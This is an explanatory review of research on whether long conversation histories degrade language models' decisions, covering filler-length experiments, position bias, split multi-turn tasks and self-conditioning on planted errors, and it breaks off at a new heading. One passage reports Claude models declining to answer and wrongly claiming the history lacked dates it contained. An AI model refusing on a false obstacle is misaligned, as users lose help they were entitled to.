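# Long context and decision quality in language models: what replacing the history with a summary shows

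## What a model reads at each turn, and how a summary can test its effect

A large language model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Chat assistants run on these models, and so do agents, in which a model takes actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reads the results before acting again. In both cases the text the model reads grows with each turn, and models often do worse as it grows. In long conversations they also tend to settle on an option early, repeat themselves and stop trying alternatives.

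Researchers disagree about whether the accumulated text causes these bad choices or merely accompanies them. A simple way to test this is to replace the conversation so far with a short summary, let the model continue from there, and see whether its choices improve. The results are harder to interpret than they seem, partly because of how a model receives a conversation.

### Tokens, attention and the resent transcript

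Models read text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. OpenAI counts the reply and any written-out reasoning against the same limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for most current Claude models. A mechanism called attention lets tokens draw on one another, with a weight for each pair. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many. Anthropic's engineers suspect that this makes it harder for models to handle all the pairs in long inputs, which is a plausible explanation but not a measured result.

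A model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. (A turn is one message from a user or an environment, followed by the model's reply or action.) At each turn, the software around the model sends it the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, with the new message at the end. This is the default procedure in Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*. Some newer features store the transcript on the provider's servers, but the model still reads the same text, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in a stored chain of responses as input. If each turn adds 300 tokens, the model reads 300 tokens at turn 1 and 30,000 at turn 100.

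The arrangement is wasteful, but it makes experiments possible, because the model's "memory" of a conversation is only text that a program assembles before each request. An experimenter can delete, shorten or rewrite any of it. Anthropic also lets developers write earlier assistant messages that the model never produced. The contents of a "full history" depend on the model, though. Anthropic's interface removes the reasoning from previous turns on older Claude models but keeps it by default on recent ones, so a full history now includes more of the model's own writing than it used to.

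### Wrong answers and biased choices

Decision quality is how good a model's choices are by some fixed measure. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match a known right answer. Accuracy works well for a stock count but poorly for a search, where a model may find a decent option and miss a much better one.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reward on search tasks with that of a simple program. In one task, the model can query the height of a hidden curve at 48 points between 0 and 10. The reward is the greatest height found, as a fraction of the greatest possible. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 0.72. A program a few lines long, which spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and places the rest close to the best point so far, got 0.97, so 48 queries were enough for a much higher score.

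Premature commitment means settling before the evidence or the budget justifies it, and under-exploration means trying too few different options to find the good ones. Both occurred in a failed run on the same task, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, spread its first six queries over the curve and clustered the other 42 around minor peaks.

Regret measures what the choices cost. Suppose option $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and the best option pays $\mu^*$. If the model picks $a_t$ at turn $t$, its regret after $T$ turns is

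$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

With two slot machines that pay 0.6 and 0.4 per pull, a player who pulls the worse one 30 times in 100 has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6.

A model can also have a directional bias, meaning that it favours one kind of choice regardless of merit, such as repeating its previous choice. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a bias of this kind by asking the same multiple-choice questions several times, with the right answer always at (A), then always at (B), and so on. In one setting, the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from (A) to (B).

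Error and bias are different outcomes, and either can occur without the other. If two options pay exactly the same and a model repeats its last pick 90% of the time, it is heavily biased, yet none of its choices is wrong and its regret is zero. A model that misreads figures at random makes many errors but favors no option. This difference can help identify why a model errs in a long conversation. If the length only makes the model less accurate at reading the facts, its errors should mostly scatter, but if the model follows its own earlier replies, its errors should favor those replies. Readers can't distinguish these causes from accuracy alone.

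### Five versions of the context

In this section, $u_t$ is the message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the model's reply, and $C_t$ is everything the model reads before it writes $r_t$. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) defines three experimental conditions in these terms, and two others common in this literature fit the same notation.

A stock count, extended from one of Şenol's examples, shows how they differ. A user reports movements of one part, and after each report the model states how many crates warehouse B holds.

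| Turn | Message | True count | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B opens with 120 crates | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | B ships 30 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | B receives 25 from warehouse A | 115 | 105 |
| 4 | B scraps 15 damaged crates | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | Correction: the shipment at turn 2 was 20, not 30 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | Warehouse A receives 60 from a supplier | 110 | 100 |
| 7 | B receives 40 | 150 | 140 |
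| 8 | How many crates does B hold now? | 150 | ? |

The model slips once, at turn 3, and then carries the slip along. Each later sum is right, given the wrong total before it. What it reads at turn 8 depends on the condition:

| Condition | Context at turn *t* | What the model reads at turn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | $(u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$ | Eight messages and seven replies, five of them ten crates short |
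| User messages only | $(u_1, \dots, u_t)$ | Eight messages and no running totals |
| Last *L* turns | $(u_{t-L}, r_{t-L}, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$ | With *L* = 2, the two latest deliveries, the totals 100 and 140, and the question |
| Running summary | $(m_{t-1}, u_t)$ | A note on B's stock, perhaps "140 crates after a delivery of 40", and the question |
| Verified state | $(s_{t-1}, u_t)$ | A ledger line giving 150 crates, and the question |

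If the model reads only the user messages, every fact is still available, but it has to redo the whole sum. Keeping only the last *L* turns is a form of clearing, which means deleting older turns without replacing them. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can work this way, dropping the oldest text first. In the example, this removes the opening stock and leaves only wrong totals to build on.

The running summary $m_{t-1}$ is a text that the model or its software writes from the history and updates as turns pass. It removes the error here if the writer adds up the movements again, but not if the writer copies the latest reply. The verified state $s_{t-1}$ comes from an exact program, so it is correct by construction. Şenol tests this state in 100-turn dialogues and treats it as an upper reference for compact memory, since a real summarizer would make mistakes.

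Actual systems combine a summary with some of the original history. JafariRaviz and colleagues summarize only at intervals of several queries, and the record builds up again between summaries. If the last summary came after turn $k$, the model reads $(m_k, u_{k+1}, r_{k+1}, \dots, u_t)$, which still includes its most recent replies.

### What an improvement would prove

If accumulated context causes a model's bad choices, replacing it with a summary should lead to better ones. JafariRaviz and colleagues suspected that a long record was misleading models into poor solutions, so they tried periodic summaries on their search tasks.

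The prediction is reasonable, but it is hard to infer the cause of an improvement, because a summary changes several things at once and any one of them could produce the whole gain. The text becomes shorter. The model's own earlier replies disappear or survive only in paraphrase. The order and prominence of the facts also change. For example, a count that sat between two irrelevant deliveries now appears by itself, right next to the question.

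Some summaries also steer the model. For the hidden curve, JafariRaviz and colleagues use a summary that sorts the points already tried, marks the unexplored gaps between them and prompts the model to consider whether it is stuck near a local peak. They correctly say that this adds no new information about the curve. But it does give the model advice, and the same advice might well have helped a model that kept its full history.

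Şenol acknowledges the same weakness in the verified state, which shortens the context, removes the replies and supplies a correct count all at once. He writes that it "tests a mitigation, not a mechanism". Comparing other pairs of conditions helps narrow down the cause. The full history and the version with only the user's messages contain the same information from the user, so a gap between their results suggests that the model's replies have an effect. But deleting the replies also shortens the text and moves the messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the gap to the content of the replies alone. To isolate the effect of that content, an experimenter would need a length-matched control, in which neutral text of the same length replaces the replies.

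If decisions don't improve with the summary, the result is also ambiguous. The summary might remove something harmful but also lose a needed fact, and the two effects could cancel. Or it might preserve the model's commitment to an earlier choice. A note that option 2 looks best so far can keep a model committed to option 2 as firmly as the forty turns it replaced.

### From "lost in the middle" to "context rot"

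Concern about long inputs predates the summary test. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the very start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the leading models at the time, could drop by more than 20%, and at worst it fell below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages at all. Given only the right passage, the model scored 88.3%.

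Newer models mostly no longer show this weakness on that test. Li and colleagues repeated it with 20 documents and found that, in English, scores at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. The weakness remains on other tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem among other, unanswered maths problems, and four recent models scored between 16 and 56 points lower when the target was in the middle than when it was at the end. The exact sizes are uncertain because each condition had only 50 problems. In tests with about 8,000 tokens of context, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study back to within 4 points of their end-position scores.

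A long conversation resembles the second setup more than the first, since older facts sit among many others of the same kind. Unlike the second setup, it always has the newest question last, so the model could lose track of the material needed to answer it. A summary moves that material towards the end, and might help for that reason alone.

A Hacker News user called Workaccount2 proposed the term "context rot" in a comment that Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted on 18 June 2025. The commenter saw output quality fall as context grew, noticeably from around 100,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5, and suggested regularly summarizing the session and pasting the summary into a new one. Hamel (2025), in *P6*, credits the term to Kelly Hong of the database company Chroma, but Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) came out on 14 July, almost four weeks after Willison's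 post. The remedy has since become a product feature called compaction, used mainly to keep a conversation going when the context window is nearly full. Whether it also improves choices when the window has plenty of room left is a separate question.

In Chroma's report, which tested 18 models, the term refers to what happens as inputs get longer. The original comment was less tidy. It said that models "poison their own context", and that the rot was worst when the context had filled up with distractions and dead ends. That mixes at least two causes, and the research since then offers four competing explanations:

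- Length itself does the harm, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes losses even when nothing in the text distracts the model.
- Models are misled by their own earlier replies, so that a premature answer or an early error shapes what follows, as in several studies that Şenol reviews.
- The bias lies in how the model decides, whatever the context, much as the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested favour certain answer letters even in short prompts.
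- The full history helps and compression damages decisions, because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out about the middle of a long text, material that is hard to use may still be in use.

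## First view: length itself makes models worse

If length itself makes models worse, the content of the extra text shouldn't matter. Thirty thousand tokens of blank space should hurt a model's performance about as much as thirty thousand tokens of old conversation. Any summary that keeps the needed facts should help, simply because it is shorter. Du, Tian and colleagues tested the prediction about blank space in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), and their experiments are the best evidence for this view.

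### Essays, spaces and masked text

The researchers took problems that models usually solve and split each one into a question and all the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. They chose the start for the evidence because Liu and colleagues had found that models use facts best when they appear at the beginning or end of a text. The layout resembles a long chat in which the user's last message asks about something in the first.

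The problems came from four tasks. In VarSum, the model gets the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and here the evidence includes worked steps. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions with four options, and in HumanEval the model must write short programs that match a description. Two small open models did every task: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a claimed context window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct, with 32,000.

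Long inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when it can still find the right passage, though people often blame these failures on retrieval. In separate runs, the researchers tested retrieval by asking the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same share as with no filler. Yet its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gets about 25%, so Llama lost almost two thirds of its margin over chance.

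The researchers then made the filler less distracting. First they replaced the essays with spaces, which carry almost no information. Next they moved the spaces to the front, putting the evidence right beside the question. Finally, they moved the evidence back to the start and masked the filler, blocking attention to those tokens so that the model could draw only on the evidence and the question. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

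| Model and task | Score without filler (%) | Essays | Spaces | Spaces first, evidence beside question | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
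| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

All 32 entries are losses, which is hard to explain unless length does some harm. For example, in one failed run with 25,000 spaces, the model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It restated the problem and correctly found that x2 is 100. Three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and gave up. Without the spaces, it answered 146 straight away.

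Length can explain more of the loss on some tasks than on others, though. Llama's loss on MMLU hardly changes across the columns, so the essays did little more harm than plain spaces. On VarSum, its loss shrinks from 85 points with essays to 48 with spaces, and to 20 once the evidence is beside the question. If those effects add up, about three quarters of the original loss came from the filler's content and the distance to the evidence. VarSum is also the task most like keeping track of a conversation, because the model has to pick a few current values out of many similar ones.

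### Distance and volume

Even when masking limits the model to exactly the same words as in the short problem, the model still does worse. The remaining difference is that the question is 30,000 positions further from the evidence.

Position matters because of how these models compute attention. Llama and Mistral rotate the internal vectors of each token by an angle that depends on its place in the text. Leaving out a constant factor, the score that sets how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

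$$q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two tokens and $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. Masked filler changes $R$ for every pair that links the question to the evidence, and that change affects everything the model computes from those pairs.

Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier work that attributes it to a bias in the positions a model is trained on. Such a bias could arise because a text of $N$ tokens contains only $N - d$ pairs that are $d$ tokens apart. In a text of 8,000 tokens, 7,999 pairs are neighbors and only 1,000 are 7,000 tokens apart. Short training texts contain no long gaps. A model therefore learns far more about short distances than long ones, and may handle long ones badly even when nothing lies between the two tokens.

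This explanation fits the fourth column of losses less well than the third. With the spaces in front, the evidence is as close to the question as in the short problem, but the models still lost between 7 and 20 points. Here the volume of text is a likelier cause. A token's attention weights always sum to one, so 30,000 spaces can take up a good share of the total even if each gets very little. Long runs of spaces are also rare in ordinary text, so the strangeness of the input may have hurt the models more than its size. "Length" in this debate therefore covers at least two things, distance and volume, and a summary reduces both.

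One weakness of the experiments is that the recitation test only shows that a model can copy the evidence when asked. The model might still overlook part of it while solving the problem. Recitation also wasn't always close to perfect. At 30,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's exact-recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points, and Llama's on VarSum fell by 17. The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title fits Llama on MMLU much better than it fits the full set of results.

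The researchers also ran each experiment only once. With no filler, Mistral scored 70.6% on GSM8K in the essay experiment and 64.2% in the one with spaces in front, so scores can differ by about six points even without filler. Llama's loss on VarSum with masked filler was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. The large losses are too many and too consistent to be noise, but I wouldn't rely on the ranking of neighboring columns.

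### Copying the evidence into a fresh prompt

If length is the problem, shortening the input should fix it, and Du and colleagues tested that too. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. This amounts to a fairly clean summary experiment, because the short version keeps the original wording. It has one large advantage over a running summary, which is that the model already has the question when it selects what to keep.

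The procedure raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input contained 26,250 tokens of essays, and from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. Perhaps 6 points of the 31-point gain with the essays therefore came from the extra step of copying, and the rest from removing the essays, which were both long and distracting.

GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gained less. On the harder of two question-answering sets in RULER, a long-context test, the benefit grew from 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 at 32,000, which fits the length view. But it shrank to 2.2 points at 128,000, possibly because the right documents are harder to pick out when there are more of them, so the short prompt more often lacks something. Summarizing a long conversation poses the same problem.

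### Larger models lost much less

The strongest evidence against the general claim comes from the same study. Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with spaces between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both scored 100% on VarSum at every length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini lost 3.9 on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Across the four tasks, these two models lost an average of 1.3 points, whereas Llama and Mistral lost 23.7 under the same conditions.

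VarSum was too easy to reveal a small weakness in the commercial models, and there are no results for those models with essays or with masked filler, since masking requires access to a model's internals that companies don't offer. Even so, their average loss of 1.3 points in runs without repeats is close to zero, which suggests that 30,000 extra tokens don't affect every language model the way they affected Llama and Mistral.

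The third commercial model was a version of Claude, and its results need more caution. It is labeled Claude-3.5 in the table but Claude-3.7-Sonnet in the text. Its VarSum and HumanEval rows are also identical: 90.2% without filler, then losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. Two unrelated tasks are unlikely to produce the same four numbers, so one row is probably a copying error.

Claude's MMLU score fell by 67.6 points at 30,000 spaces, to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt asked for only the number of the correct option, so a likely explanation is that Claude often replied in some other form, for example by asking what the blank space was for, and the scoring program marked the reply wrong. Nobody can confirm this without seeing the replies, and the drop shouldn't count as a loss of reasoning ability.

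There are smaller errors in other numbers. The text gives Gemini's gain on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens as 8.6 points, but the table lists that gain at 15,000 tokens. Llama's HumanEval loss with spaces is 19.4 points in the text and 31.7 in the detailed table. None of these errors changes the main pattern of a large loss in two small models and a small loss in two large ones.

### What fell in eighteen models, and what did not

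Chroma's study covers more models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all 18 did worse as inputs grew. Most of its tests hide a "needle", a sentence that answers a question, in a "haystack" of essays or research papers. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question and tried eight input lengths and eleven positions. On short inputs, the better models could find even needles whose wording had little in common with the question. On long inputs, they found these needles much less often, while their accuracy fell less for needles that closely matched the question.

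The position of the needle made no notable difference, so this weakness was different from the one in *Lost in the Middle*. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same subject with the wrong answer, lowered scores. For example, the distractor might give a professor's writing advice when the question was about a classmate's. Four distractors lowered scores further, and the drop grew as the input got longer.

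These results fit the length view, but they don't isolate length the way masking does, because a longer haystack also contains more sentences that the model might mistake for the needle. In one comparison, Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences, which breaks up the argument but leaves the number of tokens essentially the same. All 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text. Chroma offers no explanation for this, and nobody has a firm one. Still, two texts of equal length can harm performance by different amounts, so length can't be the only factor, even when the task is just to find one sentence.

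The test most like a real conversation used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. Models answered 306 questions using either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did clearly better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

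This result is weaker support for replacing history with a summary than it seems, because the short prompts were built from labels that marked the relevant passages, plus some corrections by hand, so nothing needed was missing. The comparison also changes more than length, since the short prompts leave out thousands of irrelevant or misleading sentences. Chroma points out that a model with the full history has to find the relevant passages before it can reason about them, a step that the short version removes.

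The Claude and GPT models failed in different ways. Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. In the needle tests, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer when distractors were present. So long inputs made Claude models more hesitant, which is the opposite of premature commitment, while the GPT models' confident errors look more like it.

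An older case shows that hesitation can account for a large loss. In a 2023 test of Claude 2.1, described by Willison, the model scored 27% when it had to answer from one sentence buried in a long document. When Anthropic had the reply begin with a phrase announcing the most relevant sentence in the context, the score rose to 98%. The document was just as long as before, so the model must already have been able to find the sentence.

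Chroma also had models copy a list of repeated words with one odd word in it, such as "apples" in a long run of "apple". The models mostly managed this on short lists, but all of them got worse as the lists grew from 25 words to 10,000. They placed the odd word correctly more often when it came early. Some kept writing the common word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini models produced words that were not in the input, typically starting at about 500 to 750 words. The output in this task grows with the input, so more of the text the model reads is its own output. This may contribute as much as the number of tokens to a model's failure to stop repeating "apple".

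### Long-context scores in 2026

All these models are old now, and long-context scores have risen quickly since. Labs' recent results often include two kinds of test, MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The hard version has eight of these requests, called "needles". In GraphWalks, the model reads a list of links between randomly named nodes and has to follow them. In the breadth-first search ("BFS") version, it has to search outward from a starting node, step by step.

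OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives MRCR scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives results on Google's own version of MRCR, which are not comparable with OpenAI's. The website Agentpedia reports GraphWalks F1 scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8. An F1 score is lower when a model misses correct nodes or names wrong ones.

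| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longer input | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8 (512K–1M) | 17.7 |
| OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) | 3.7 |
| Google MRCR v2, 8 needles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 (128K, average) | 26.3 (1M) | 58.6 |
| Google MRCR v2, 8 needles | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 (128K, average) | 54.0 (1M) | 37.8 |
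| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | 17.8 |
| GraphWalks BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | 11.7 |

Every model still does worse on the longer input, and the newer model in each pair declines less. GPT-6 Astra made no errors between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, several times the length at which the Hacker News commenter noticed "context rot" in Gemini 2.5. At 128,000 tokens, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports an average of 97.0%. Anthropic's benchmark table for *Claude Fable 5.2* has no long-context test, so the Mythos 5 scores are the nearest published comparison for that family.

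The GraphWalks figures probably overstate the effect of length because, as Chroma notes, a longer input in this test means a larger graph, which is a harder problem in itself. On a simpler GraphWalks question, which asks only for the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scores 97.5 with a million tokens, according to Agentpedia. The model could evidently still read the graph at that length, so much of its trouble with BFS may come from the extra steps.

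MRCR has the opposite limitation. It keeps the number of needles constant, but it mainly tests whether a model can find and copy the right passage. Du and colleagues' main finding was that a model can do this almost perfectly and still fail to use what it copied, so an excellent MRCR score doesn't refute that finding. The better evidence against a general length effect is still their own result with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both far weaker than today's models. It would be surprising if 30,000 spaces seriously harmed GPT-6 Astra's performance, but only repeating the experiment would show whether they do.

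Whether a history of a few thousand tokens is long enough to make a model worse depends heavily on the model. If each of the 48 queries in the hidden-curve task adds 100 tokens, the full history ends at 4,800. Frontier models handle inputs a hundred times as long, so length is a poor explanation when one of them searches badly. It remains a plausible explanation for a small open model, since Llama lost 11.0 points on VarSum and 11.3 on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens between the evidence and the question.

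### From wrong answers to bad decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with one right answer, but people who use models for longer work have complained of broader problems. In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped obeying its instructions. Coding sessions also fill up with failed attempts and outdated versions of files, so his comment doesn't show whether length itself caused the problems.

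It isn't obvious how length alone would make models settle early or repeat old choices, the faults that make long conversations go wrong. These errors lean in one direction, whereas misreading the record should mostly cause scattered errors. Du and colleagues report how often Llama got MMLU questions wrong, but not which options it picked. If its wrong answers at 30,000 tokens had clustered on one option, that would suggest that length can bias choices in one direction as well as cause scattered errors.

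The two could be connected if a model that can't make good use of a long record falls back on whatever is easiest, such as the latest result or its last choice. In a search, it would then look committed to an option when it had only lost track of the others. This is plausible, but it is a second hypothesis, and the filler experiments don't test it.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, comes closer to testing decisions. Models ran a simulated vending machine business for many days, ordering stock and setting prices. Even the best models had runs that collapsed, in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity, and they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context window filled up.

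That counts against the simple idea that an agent works well until its memory fills up and then breaks down. It is weaker evidence against the idea that length itself makes decisions worse. In most runs the software passed on only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, so after an early point the model read about the same amount of text every day. If a full window made each decision slightly worse, a collapse could come on any later day, with no link to the day the window filled.

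*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes an agent playing Pokémon. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent's choices tended to shift toward repeating actions from its history instead of making new plans. This is the observation that best matches the complaint about repetition, but Google calls it anecdotal, and it concerns a single agent on a model that is now several generations old.

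The evidence also doesn't clearly show that length is the cause. Much of the 100,000 tokens added to the agent's context was a record of its own earlier moves, and those were the moves it repeated. A length-matched control could separate the effect of length from the effect of that record.

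## Second view: models are misled by their own earlier replies

The second view is that long conversations go wrong because a model builds on its own earlier replies, even when they were premature or mistaken. If so, the amount of text should matter little. A conversation of a few messages could go as badly as a very long one, and replacing the old replies with neutral text of the same length should help about as much as deleting them.

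### One task in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models usually solve in one go and split each into pieces, which they call shards. In one school maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The next three messages say that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that he wants 60. Only the fifth says that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

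The tasks came from six families: short programs, database queries, function calls (instructions to other software), school maths, table captions and document summaries. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which shard to reveal next. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Splitting the task lowered scores by 39% on average. The paper also gives averages of 90% for whole tasks and 65% for split ones, which would be a drop of 28%, but the model-by-model results support the larger figure. GPT-4.1, for example, kept 61.8% of its single-message score.

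Rewording the tasks can't explain the loss, because the models kept 95.1% of their original scores when they got all the shards at once, as a bulleted list in a single message. Length probably doesn't explain it either, since every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and all except the summaries typically fitted within 8,000. In a further test with 31 tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse when a task came in two messages instead of one, and splitting it into as many as eight did not make the loss proportionally larger.

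Scores fell mostly because the models became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, a measure of how well the model can do, with the 10th. Splitting the tasks lowered the 90th percentile by 16% and more than doubled the gap between the two percentiles, to about 50 points. The same model could therefore solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. This is what we would expect if a single bad reply early on can ruin the rest of the conversation.

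### Early answers

Laban and colleagues propose premature answers as the main cause. A model that answers before it has all the facts has to guess the missing ones, and its guesses then stay in the context alongside what the user said. In the maths and programming tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first tried a full answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

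The difference is large, but it is only a correlation, because nobody controlled when the models answered. The tasks that models answer early may also be the ones they find hard. But other evidence also supports this view. Successive answers within a conversation grew longer, and even the correct programs averaged 850 characters after a split conversation, compared with 668 after a single message. The models seem to have kept patching their first draft instead of starting again.

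One of the paper's remedies tests the idea better. After the last shard, the simulated user said that the earlier answers were wrong, restated every shard in a list and asked for one more try. This raised GPT-4o's score over four task families from 59.1 to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. Since a conversation ended as soon as the model got the answer right, only failed conversations received the extra message, and GPT-4o then solved about 43% of those tasks. It would have solved about 78% of them in fresh conversations, even if they included every task it failed in that setting.

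Both versions put all the facts in the final message, so the difference must come from the text before it. That text included the model's wrong answers and the user's scattered messages, and the user had just told the model that it was wrong. The experiment shows that the earlier conversation does harm, but not which part is responsible.

Having its own replies in the context doesn't always hurt a model. Laban and colleagues also split a translation task, so that each message added two sentences of a German document and the model translated everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. The earlier translations stay correct when new sentences arrive, whereas the last message in the snowball problem changes the whole answer, so an early reply can mislead the model.

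### Histories with planted errors

Splitting a task over several turns adds replies and also changes when the facts arrive. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) kept the facts the same and changed only the replies. Their task resembles the crate count in the first section. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

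The researchers counted a reply as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. By this measure, the crate counter made only one error. Any rise in the error rate therefore comes from new mistakes, not old ones carried forward.

To find out why the error rate rose, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The format and number of turns stayed the same, so the histories must have been about equally long. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

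The experiment also found a length effect, since models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a flawless history. Larger models largely overcame this effect. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors grew. This is strong evidence that the two effects are separate, at least over 100 short turns.

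Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, or because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, had weakened their tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Asking the ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

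This seems to conflict with the split tasks, where the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. But the tasks differ in what a model can recover by thinking. To update a total, a model needs only the total, a word and the list. In a split task, it has to separate the user's requirements from its own guesses. Laban and colleagues also found that reasoning models wrote replies 33% longer on average, which gave them more room for guesses. Reasoning may therefore protect a model better from copying errors than from its own assumptions, though nobody has tested this directly.

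### Dialogue without bad replies

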